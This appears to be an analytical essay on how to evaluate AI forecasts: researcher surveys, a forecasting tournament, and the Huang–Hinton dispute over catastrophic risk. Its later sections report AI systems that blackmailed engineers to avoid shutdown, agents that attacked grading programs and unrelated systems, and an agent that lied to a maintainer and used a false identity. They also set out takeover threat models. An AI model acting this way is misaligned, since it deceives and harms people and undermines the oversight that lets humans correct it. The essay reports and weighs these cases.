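Surveys avoid the bias of hearing only from people who choose to speak in public. Grace and her colleagues have repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. The table shows the year by which respondents as a group gave this a 50% chance of happening.

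| Survey | Respondents | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2019 (a different team) | 296 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran the 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They changed some definitions for new respondents, so the 2019 row is only roughly comparable. But they asked people who had answered in 2016 the original questions, as a team member points out in a comment on *2022 AI expert survey results*. AI Impacts had not published a newer round by January 2026.

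The date by which the typical researcher thought human-level AI as likely as not barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the 2022 survey closed and almost a year before the 2023 survey. Hinton and Bengio made their big revisions between the two surveys, so they were part of a general shift, but they went further than the typical researcher. Both gave ranges ending in 2043, four years before the surveyed date.

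The wording of the question affected researchers' forecasts even more than ChatGPT did. In the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), some researchers gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. Others, asked when every occupation could be fully automated, gave the same odds by 2116. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers.

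Survey results may also mislead if the people who reply differ from those who don't. In an earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller told the 100 most cited AI researchers that the results would reflect the field's views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". Only about 15% of the people contacted for the 2023 survey replied. In the journal version of their study, Grace and colleagues (2025) checked for signs that respondents were unusual, but such checks can compare only traits known for both respondents and non-respondents, such as where they work.

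#### How the milestones turned out

The surveys also asked about narrower achievements, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 researchers expected AI to translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person by 2024, which was about right. They expected it to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and chatbots were doing that by 2023. They were least accurate on mathematics, expecting AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90.

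Physical tasks, by contrast, have taken longer than the same researchers expected. They predicted that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but none could. They expected AI to be able to drive a truck in 2027. Companies have begun to run trucks without drivers, but only on a few routes.

### The 2022 tournament

People answering a survey have little reason to work hard on their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tried to fix this with a tournament from June to October 2022 that rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. The 169 participants were "superforecasters", who have excellent records on short-range questions, and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right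 and wrong*.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

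The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the olympiad gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a logarithmic score of 3.8. Both are slightly worse than the scores for Hinton's forecast about radiologists, if he was 95% sure of it. Hinton expected too much of AI and the superforecasters, the best forecasters available, expected too little, but a reader who counts the radiologist forecast against Hinton should judge the superforecasters' olympiad forecast the same way.

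The participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

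Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked near the third percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Gates's tie with the no-change rule therefore looks fairly normal. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

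Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though it was no more accurate than extending the trend. This is a good reason to give a survey median more weight than any one famous person's forecast, but the gain depends on people making different mistakes. When nearly everyone underestimates AI, as in 2022, the median is too low as well.

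### The panel that is still running

In 2025 the institute began regular surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public, which it plans to continue for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the design. Asking the same people repeatedly lets researchers see who changes their mind and in which direction.

Early results suggest that experts still underestimate how fast software will improve. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports one round in which the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a hard coding benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, more than four years earlier than forecast.

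The panel's medians can hide wide disagreement. In 2025 the institute asked how likely it was that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or higher, and another quarter at 30% or lower. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, as an example of a breakthrough whose date is very hard to predict.

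The newest rounds are mostly too recent to score. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, covers AGI dates and, for the first time, repeats a first-round question about AI's impact on society by 2040. The median expert in the first round expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century".

The panel's headline numbers need careful reading. In 2025 the institute reported that experts gave a scenario of slow progress a 28% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that the experts had instead been asked what share of the panel would later say that the slow scenario fitted best. An expert who was certain that progress would be faster could still answer 28% if they expected that share of the panel to choose the slow scenario. The institute corrected its report, as comments under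 *Introducing LEAP* acknowledge. In February 2026, Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary had overstated how ready superforecasters were to believe that AI would soon out-forecast them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its advice to compare the summary with the full report is sensible.

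### Software, machines and the economy

People have mostly been too cautious about software since 2022, and their forecasts can go out of date within weeks. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports another survey, in which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 and predicted AI progress for 2025. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take mathematicians days. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the model's score of 24% was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who had answered before the announcement.

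This caution is recent. The public predictions from before 1980 were far too early, as were Gates's 1990s forecasts about speech, so readers can't correct for the caution by moving every software forecast to an earlier date.

When forecasts about physical tasks are wrong, they are usually too optimistic. The laundry robot was late, as were Gates's fruit pickers and hospital robots, and carbon removal was very late. Carbon removal has little to do with AI, but it also requires building, paying for and maintaining equipment. Far fewer forecasts have been scored for robots than for benchmarks, so there is less evidence for this pattern.

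Forecasts of AI's economic effects are the hardest to judge, because few have come due. The tournament's questions about employment in rich countries and software's share of the American economy will be answered in 2030. Until then, the best evidence comes from individual cases like radiology, where Hinton expected the effect on jobs too soon. People who underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks could easily have overestimated its economic effects.

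### Were the more worried people more accurate?

The tournament was designed partly to test whether people who fear AI also forecast it better, which would be a reason to give their fears more weight. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

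Epoch AI made a similar comparison with the 421-person survey in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This comparison groups people by their timelines, which are only loosely related to how worried they are about AI.

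Luu looked informally at well-known pessimists and found them no more accurate than the optimists. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, for example, opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

One result from the tournament favours the people who were more worried about AI. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters, and on average they gave a 24.6% probability to what AI went on to achieve, while the superforecasters gave 9.7%. But this comparison covers only four questions, and the same improvement in language models decided all of them. The experts also expected more of climate technology than the superforecasters did, and that made them less accurate. They may just expect more from new technology in general, which happened to be right for AI in 2022.

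A weak link between accuracy and worry makes sense if people disagree about something the short-range questions don't measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ mainly over how much follows from better benchmark scores, so both could forecast the scores equally well. Worry also depends on whether someone believes people will be able to control what they build.

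The zero correlation also has wide error margins, and the sample of 38 questions is small and includes many unrelated to AI. More of the tournament's questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

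## Weighing warnings of catastrophe that cannot yet be scored

In autumn 2026 Jensen Huang and Geoffrey Hinton argued about a forecast that nobody can score yet, Hinton's 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Huang was Nvidia's chief executive at the time, but he had resigned by 17 November, when Gioino (2026), in *Jensen Huang says he ‘would be honored' to return as CEO*, reported his first statement since leaving. On a New York Times podcast released on 23 September, Huang told Ezra Klein, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions," as Constantin reports. A few days earlier Huang had put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at 0%. Hinton replied in the Guardian on 13 October.

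### Huang's case and Hinton's reply

Huang's complaint about Hinton's record is wrong if taken literally. Hinton bet on neural networks for decades while most researchers expected them to fail, and his forecasts about superintelligence are not due yet. A narrower, fair complaint would be that his warning about extinction, like his forecast about radiologists, depends partly on things outside computer science, such as how well companies test their models and how quickly people notice that something has gone wrong.

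Huang also said the 10% figure was "not grounded on science". "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said. Hinton had already more or less agreed. Scribner (2026) notes in *Enough predictions* that Hinton told CNN in August that such estimates were a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to calculate a precise probability. Huang's point is a good one, since many people will hear a percentage from a Nobel laureate as a measurement. But it applies at least as much to his own figure of 0%. Nobody has the data to calculate that either, and it is the bolder claim because it leaves no room for error.

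The two figures are closer than they look, because Huang was talking about 2030 and Hinton about the coming decades. If Hinton's risk were 15%, spread evenly over 30 years, about 2 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030.

Huang's best argument is about what to do instead of predicting. He regards safety as an engineering problem that companies can solve by isolating and testing their systems. According to Huxiu's account of the interview, he said that 80% of Nvidia's work goes into verification, that AI laboratories should shift their effort from new abilities to testing, and that a laboratory unable to control its AI should close. He also backed auditors, according to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026). His position is surprisingly close to that of Hinton, who wants evidence of safety before release. They differ over who decides, since Huang opposed new laws for AI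 and thought safety was each company's responsibility, according to *AI poses 'zero' pc risk of world's end by 2030* (IANS, 2026).

Huang's 0% estimate is compatible with his advice, a few weeks earlier, that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, presents the estimate as a hardening of his position, but Huang repeated the advice to Klein in a stronger form four days after that article appeared.

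He also argued that warnings about AI can do harm, and people who issue them should take that argument seriously. He feared that young people would skip college because they expected AI to take the jobs. The evidence from radiology is only anecdotal, but it suggests that a famous scientist's forecast can put some people off a career.

Hinton answered that he was describing a risk, not forecasting an event, and gave his example of the bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison works well in one respect, because a rough number can be enough to act on. A passenger who could say only that the chance was between 2% and 30% should still stay off the bus. Hinton also responded to Huang's engineering approach, which improves by learning from failures: "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance."

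The comparison has two other weaknesses. A passenger could check the 10% against the bus company's crash records, but people disagree about the number for AI. Waiting for the next bus is also only a small inconvenience, while doing without AI would mean giving up the medical advances that Hinton himself hopes for.

### What quiet years can prove

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is the same every year, and adds up to a total of P over T years. The chance that nothing happens in the first t years is then:

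Chance of t quiet years = (1 − P)^(t/T)

Hinton has never given a fixed period for his 10 to 20% estimate of the chance of catastrophe, so 15% over 30 years is only an illustration. If the risk is the same each year, the chance of no catastrophe in the first three years is 0.85^(3/30), or 98.4%. A sceptic who sees no risk would put that chance at 100%, so three years without a catastrophe would be only very weak evidence for the sceptic's view over Hinton's.

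The last column of the table shows how little a reader should learn from three years without a catastrophe if they start out evenly divided between the forecast and a sceptic's estimate of 0%.

| Forecast | Chance of three quiet years | Belief in the forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15% over 30 years | 98.4% | 49.6% |
| 20% over 20 years | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| 30% over three years | 70% | 41.2% |
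| 50% over three years | 50% | 33.3% |

In July 2025, Hinton estimated a 20% chance of "catastrophic harm to humanity" over 20 years, according to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Unlike most of his statements, this one has a date, 2045, but that barely helps readers judge it. Even if all 30 years of the first forecast passed without a catastrophe, the reader should still give that forecast a 46% chance of being right.

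Assuming that the risk is spread evenly over time probably makes the early years look more informative than they are. In 2025 Hinton predicted superintelligence between 2029 and 2044, so he would presumably put most of the danger after the first few years.

A single catastrophe would refute Huang's forecast of 0% and give it an infinitely bad logarithmic score, but if the world ended, nobody would be left to score it. Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would not prove much either, since someone who had said 2% would have expected the same result with 98% confidence.

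### Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano has made a claim that can be tested much sooner. He led work at OpenAI on making AI do what people intend, helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and later ran AI safety at a US government institute. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he gave the Hinton Lectures in November 2026.

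On the first night, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), a takeover meant AI systems that pursue goals of their own and "call the shots". An ordinary citizen or a president, he said, could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover in this sense doesn't require mass deaths, so survivors could score the forecast. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but hoped that governments would intervene and that the true figure was therefore lower.

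A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he said the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

These numbers fit together fairly well. A risk of 10% a year adds up to 27% over three years, close to the 30% in the table, and a 50% chance over three years works out to about 21% a year. At 30%, three quiet years would move the evenly divided reader from 50% to 41%, roughly 20 times as far as they would at Hinton's 15%. They still wouldn't refute Christiano, because there would be a 70% chance of three quiet years even if he was right about the risk.

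His forecast is also hard to test because the coin-flip odds apply only if developers go at full speed. If they slow down somewhat and no catastrophe follows, his supporters and critics can still disagree about whether the slowdown made the difference. Holding him to the forecast would require defining now what counts as slowing down. A six-week delay by one company, such as Anthropic's, probably wouldn't count.

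Another of his forecasts can be scored sooner. He saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year, by November 2027, if the industry does not slow. The forecast's Brier score would be a respectable 0.11 if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, and 0.44 if it has.

Headlines have presented Christiano's figures as firmer than they were. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) treats a comparison of two round numbers as an estimate. Someone who thought the risk was 5% could have used Christiano's words. Wells's subtitle is less accurate. It has Christiano saying that AI will "probably kill most of us", but he said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely of many causes can still have a probability well under 50%.

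Constantin says his view changed partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. As with Gates and the biology exam, this is evidence that AI is becoming capable quickly. It supports the "one year" in his forecast much better than the "takeover".

### Early signs, and simpler explanations for them

A warning can also be tested before the disaster if the person giving it predicted what would come first. Hinton did this at least once, in October 2023, when he predicted that AI would learn to manipulate people to stop them switching it off (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*). By July 2025, according to dig.watch, he could point to models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down.

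That counts slightly in his favour. The blackmail took place in fictional situations that researchers had designed to see whether a model would do it. A model trained on human writing has also learned from many stories in which a threatened character or computer fights back, so it may have been continuing a familiar plot.

The incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss because they involved real computer systems. One was the attack by OpenAI's agents that Amodei cited when he called for a slowdown. In another, according to Field, a Claude agent in a UK AI Security Institute test published harmful code on a public site, then lied to the maintainer of the software there and created a false identity to pressure them. Hinton told the Guardian that people had once dismissed rogue agents that talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". He was recalling what other people thought,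 so this is weaker evidence than his October 2023 statement.

The incidents partly fit the mechanism Hinton described, in which an AI seeks control because control helps with its task. The agent in the British test treated a person as an obstacle and looked for ways around them, though nobody had asked it to.

But developers train agents to score well on tasks, so an agent that attacks the grading program, as OpenAI's did, may simply be trying to raise its score. Christiano himself gives this explanation, as does Hinton. The agent in the test had been given a challenge and could reach the open internet, so stricter isolation might have prevented the episode. Huang could reasonably cite it as an engineering failure.

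But a simple cause is not necessarily reassuring. Hinton's mechanism needs only a goal and a useful means to it, and an agent that deceives people to get a high score has both. The incidents are small cases of what he fears. In a large case, agents would keep access they no longer need, spread to more computers after the task is over, or resist being stopped. OpenAI's agents came closest to this when they attacked systems unrelated to their task.

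The more likely the incidents were to happen even if the warnings are wrong, the less they should change a reader's mind. Suppose that break-ins like these had a 90% chance of happening by 2026 if the warnings are right, and a 60% chance if they are wrong, because hasty companies make mistakes and testers deliberately look for problems. The reader who began at 50% should then move to 60%. These numbers are invented, but comparing the result with the table shows that one moderately informative sign can outweigh decades of quiet under a forecast like Hinton's.

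For the same reason, vague signs deserve little credit. Christiano said the past few months had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see" shortly before something really bad. Without a list made beforehand, almost any alarming news would fit that description. Hinton's November warning that AI could briefly disable banks or power grids is better because *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) gives it a deadline of the end of 2027. A scorer could require, for example, that an outage affect at least a million people by then and that official investigators name an AI system's actions as the main cause. Hinton gave no probability to score, but such an outage would still be a sign he named in advance.

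### The argument without the famous name

Readers can also judge the argument separately from the person making it. The case for a catastrophe through loss of control depends on roughly five steps. The table gives a probability for each step, assuming the steps above it have happened. The numbers in both columns are illustrative and are not anyone's stated views.

| Step | Worried reader | Doubtful reader |
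|---|---|---|
| AI far more capable than people arrives within 30 years | 80% | 60% |
| It pursues goals over long periods | 80% | 60% |
| Control over people would help with those goals | 70% | 50% |
| Developers fail to make it safe or to contain it | 50% | 20% |
| People fail to stop it in time | 50% | 20% |
| All five | 11% | 0.7% |

The two readers never differ by more than 30 percentage points on a single step, yet one estimates a risk more than 15 times as high as the other's. The worried reader has reached the low end of Hinton's range without relying on his reputation. But a list of steps leaves out other routes to the same disaster, such as a person deliberately using AI to cause it.

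Setting the argument out like this also shows where Huang and Hinton disagree. Huang said in 2023 that AI would pass a broad range of human tests by 2028, so he would probably accept the top row. He objects to the last two rows, arguing that AI is software, that people give it its objective, and that they can isolate and test it. Hinton in effect replied at the Toronto lectures in November, when he said that being intelligent and wanting what people want are "two very different things". Christiano is also pessimistic about the fourth step. According to Patel's summary, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

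That may be less bad than it sounds, because developers can combine several approaches. If three methods each had a 40% chance of working and were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a system clever enough to fool one kind of test may well fool the others.

Hinton knows as much as anyone about what networks can learn and how training shapes them, but he has no special knowledge of how quickly a government or a power company would react to a failure. His forecast about radiologists went wrong on that sort of question. A reader could therefore sensibly give his opinion a lot of weight on the first three rows, some on the fourth and very little on the fifth.

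A forecaster's poor record should also move an estimate of the risk towards what other informed people think, not towards zero. Huang told Klein that the track record of people who warn of doom was "literally horrible", and implied that the warning could therefore be dismissed. In the 2022 tournament, however, the more worried participants forecast about as well as the less worried ones. And judging by the survey of researchers that Alexander cites, someone who ignored Hinton and asked his colleagues instead would get an estimate not far from Hinton's.

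### Acting on a risk that nobody can measure

The usual argument for acting anyway is based on expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. With about eight billion people alive, a precaution that cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives on average, and more if future generations count. If the risk were 1% and the precaution cut it to 0.9%, it would save eight million. By this reasoning, it makes little practical difference whether Hinton's true number is 10% or 20%, or even somewhat below 1%.

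Delay could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 30 million deaths, and it would save more lives than that in expectation only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If AI could prevent 1% of deaths, the threshold would fall to less than 0.01 points. Both reductions are small to someone who believes the risk is 10%. Huang would reply that a delay might not reduce the risk at all, and the calculation doesn't show whether it would.

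The serious objection to this reasoning is that it also justifies giving in to absurd threats. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet. Even if you think the chance that he can do it is one in a billion, the expected toll is 1,000 lives, so by this reasoning you should hand it over. Anyone who reasons this way seems to have to obey whoever tells the most frightening story. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

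One reply is that 10% is far more than one in a billion, and that societies routinely act on chances much smaller than 10%. American safety rules for airliners, for instance, aim to keep any failure that would destroy the aircraft to about one in a billion flight hours. This is a good reply to people who accept a risk of a few per cent and still want to do nothing, but it doesn't answer Huang, who disputes the number.

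Another response to the mugging is to require that a warning offer more than a frightening outcome. The stranger offers no mechanism, no early signs and no support from people who understand magic. The warnings about AI offer a mechanism that critics can examine, some signs that appeared after Hinton predicted them, and support from many experts, though many others disagree. That is enough to distinguish them from the mugging, but it doesn't establish that the risk is 10%.

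Many frightening claims have an opposite that is just as frightening, and a precaution against one can make the other worse. Christiano's proposal shows the difficulty. He wants laboratories to stop improving their training methods for now, because intruders he called "extremely unsophisticated" recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company built something dangerous and then paused for safety, a rival could steal the model or the methods and carry on. He therefore wants better security first, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly a year. He admitted that few people share his view, but someone terrified of AI and someone terrified of losing a race to China could both support better security.

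This suggests starting with measures that would be worth having even if the catastrophic risk turned out to be tiny, such as better security against theft and outside audits. Huang and Hinton both accept some form of audit. A public record of containment failures, which Hinton and about 400 other scientists asked for in October, would also produce the evidence that the two men lack. A worldwide halt would mean giving up a great deal if the warnings were wrong, so it needs a much better-supported estimate of the risk.

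### Physicists and biologists who warned earlier

Scientists have warned about their own fields before, with mixed accuracy. In June 1945, a group led by James Franck, made up of physicists and chemists on the American atomic bomb project, argued that using the bomb on Japan would help start an arms race and that the American lead would last only a few years. They were right about what governments would do. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

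C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a physicist, made a much worse forecast. In 1960 he told American scientists that some nuclear weapons would certainly go off within ten years through accident, folly or madness. None did, so he was wrong to call it certain. But the Cuban missile crisis came less than two years after his speech, and few historians would say that the risk had been zero. When a forecast of disaster fails, it can show that the forecaster was too confident without showing that there was no danger.

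In 1942, during the atomic bomb project, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it almost certainly would not, and later calculations supported him. Nobody can yet settle fears about AI by calculation, because there is no equation for what a system smarter than its makers would do.

Genetic engineering is the more encouraging example. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because these might create a dangerous microbe. Most laboratories complied. At a meeting in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, researchers agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US government issued formal rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as evidence accumulated that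 the work was safer than people had feared.

Someone on Huang's side could fairly say that the biologists raised a false alarm, and someone on Hinton's could as fairly say that they paused, learned and then went ahead, delaying a few lines of research by some months. But the biologists had advantages that AI researchers lack. There were few laboratories, most of them relied on public money, and hardly any companies were competing to sell the results. The biologists could also test the danger directly by checking whether their altered bacteria survived outside the laboratory, whereas an AI system might deceive the people testing it.
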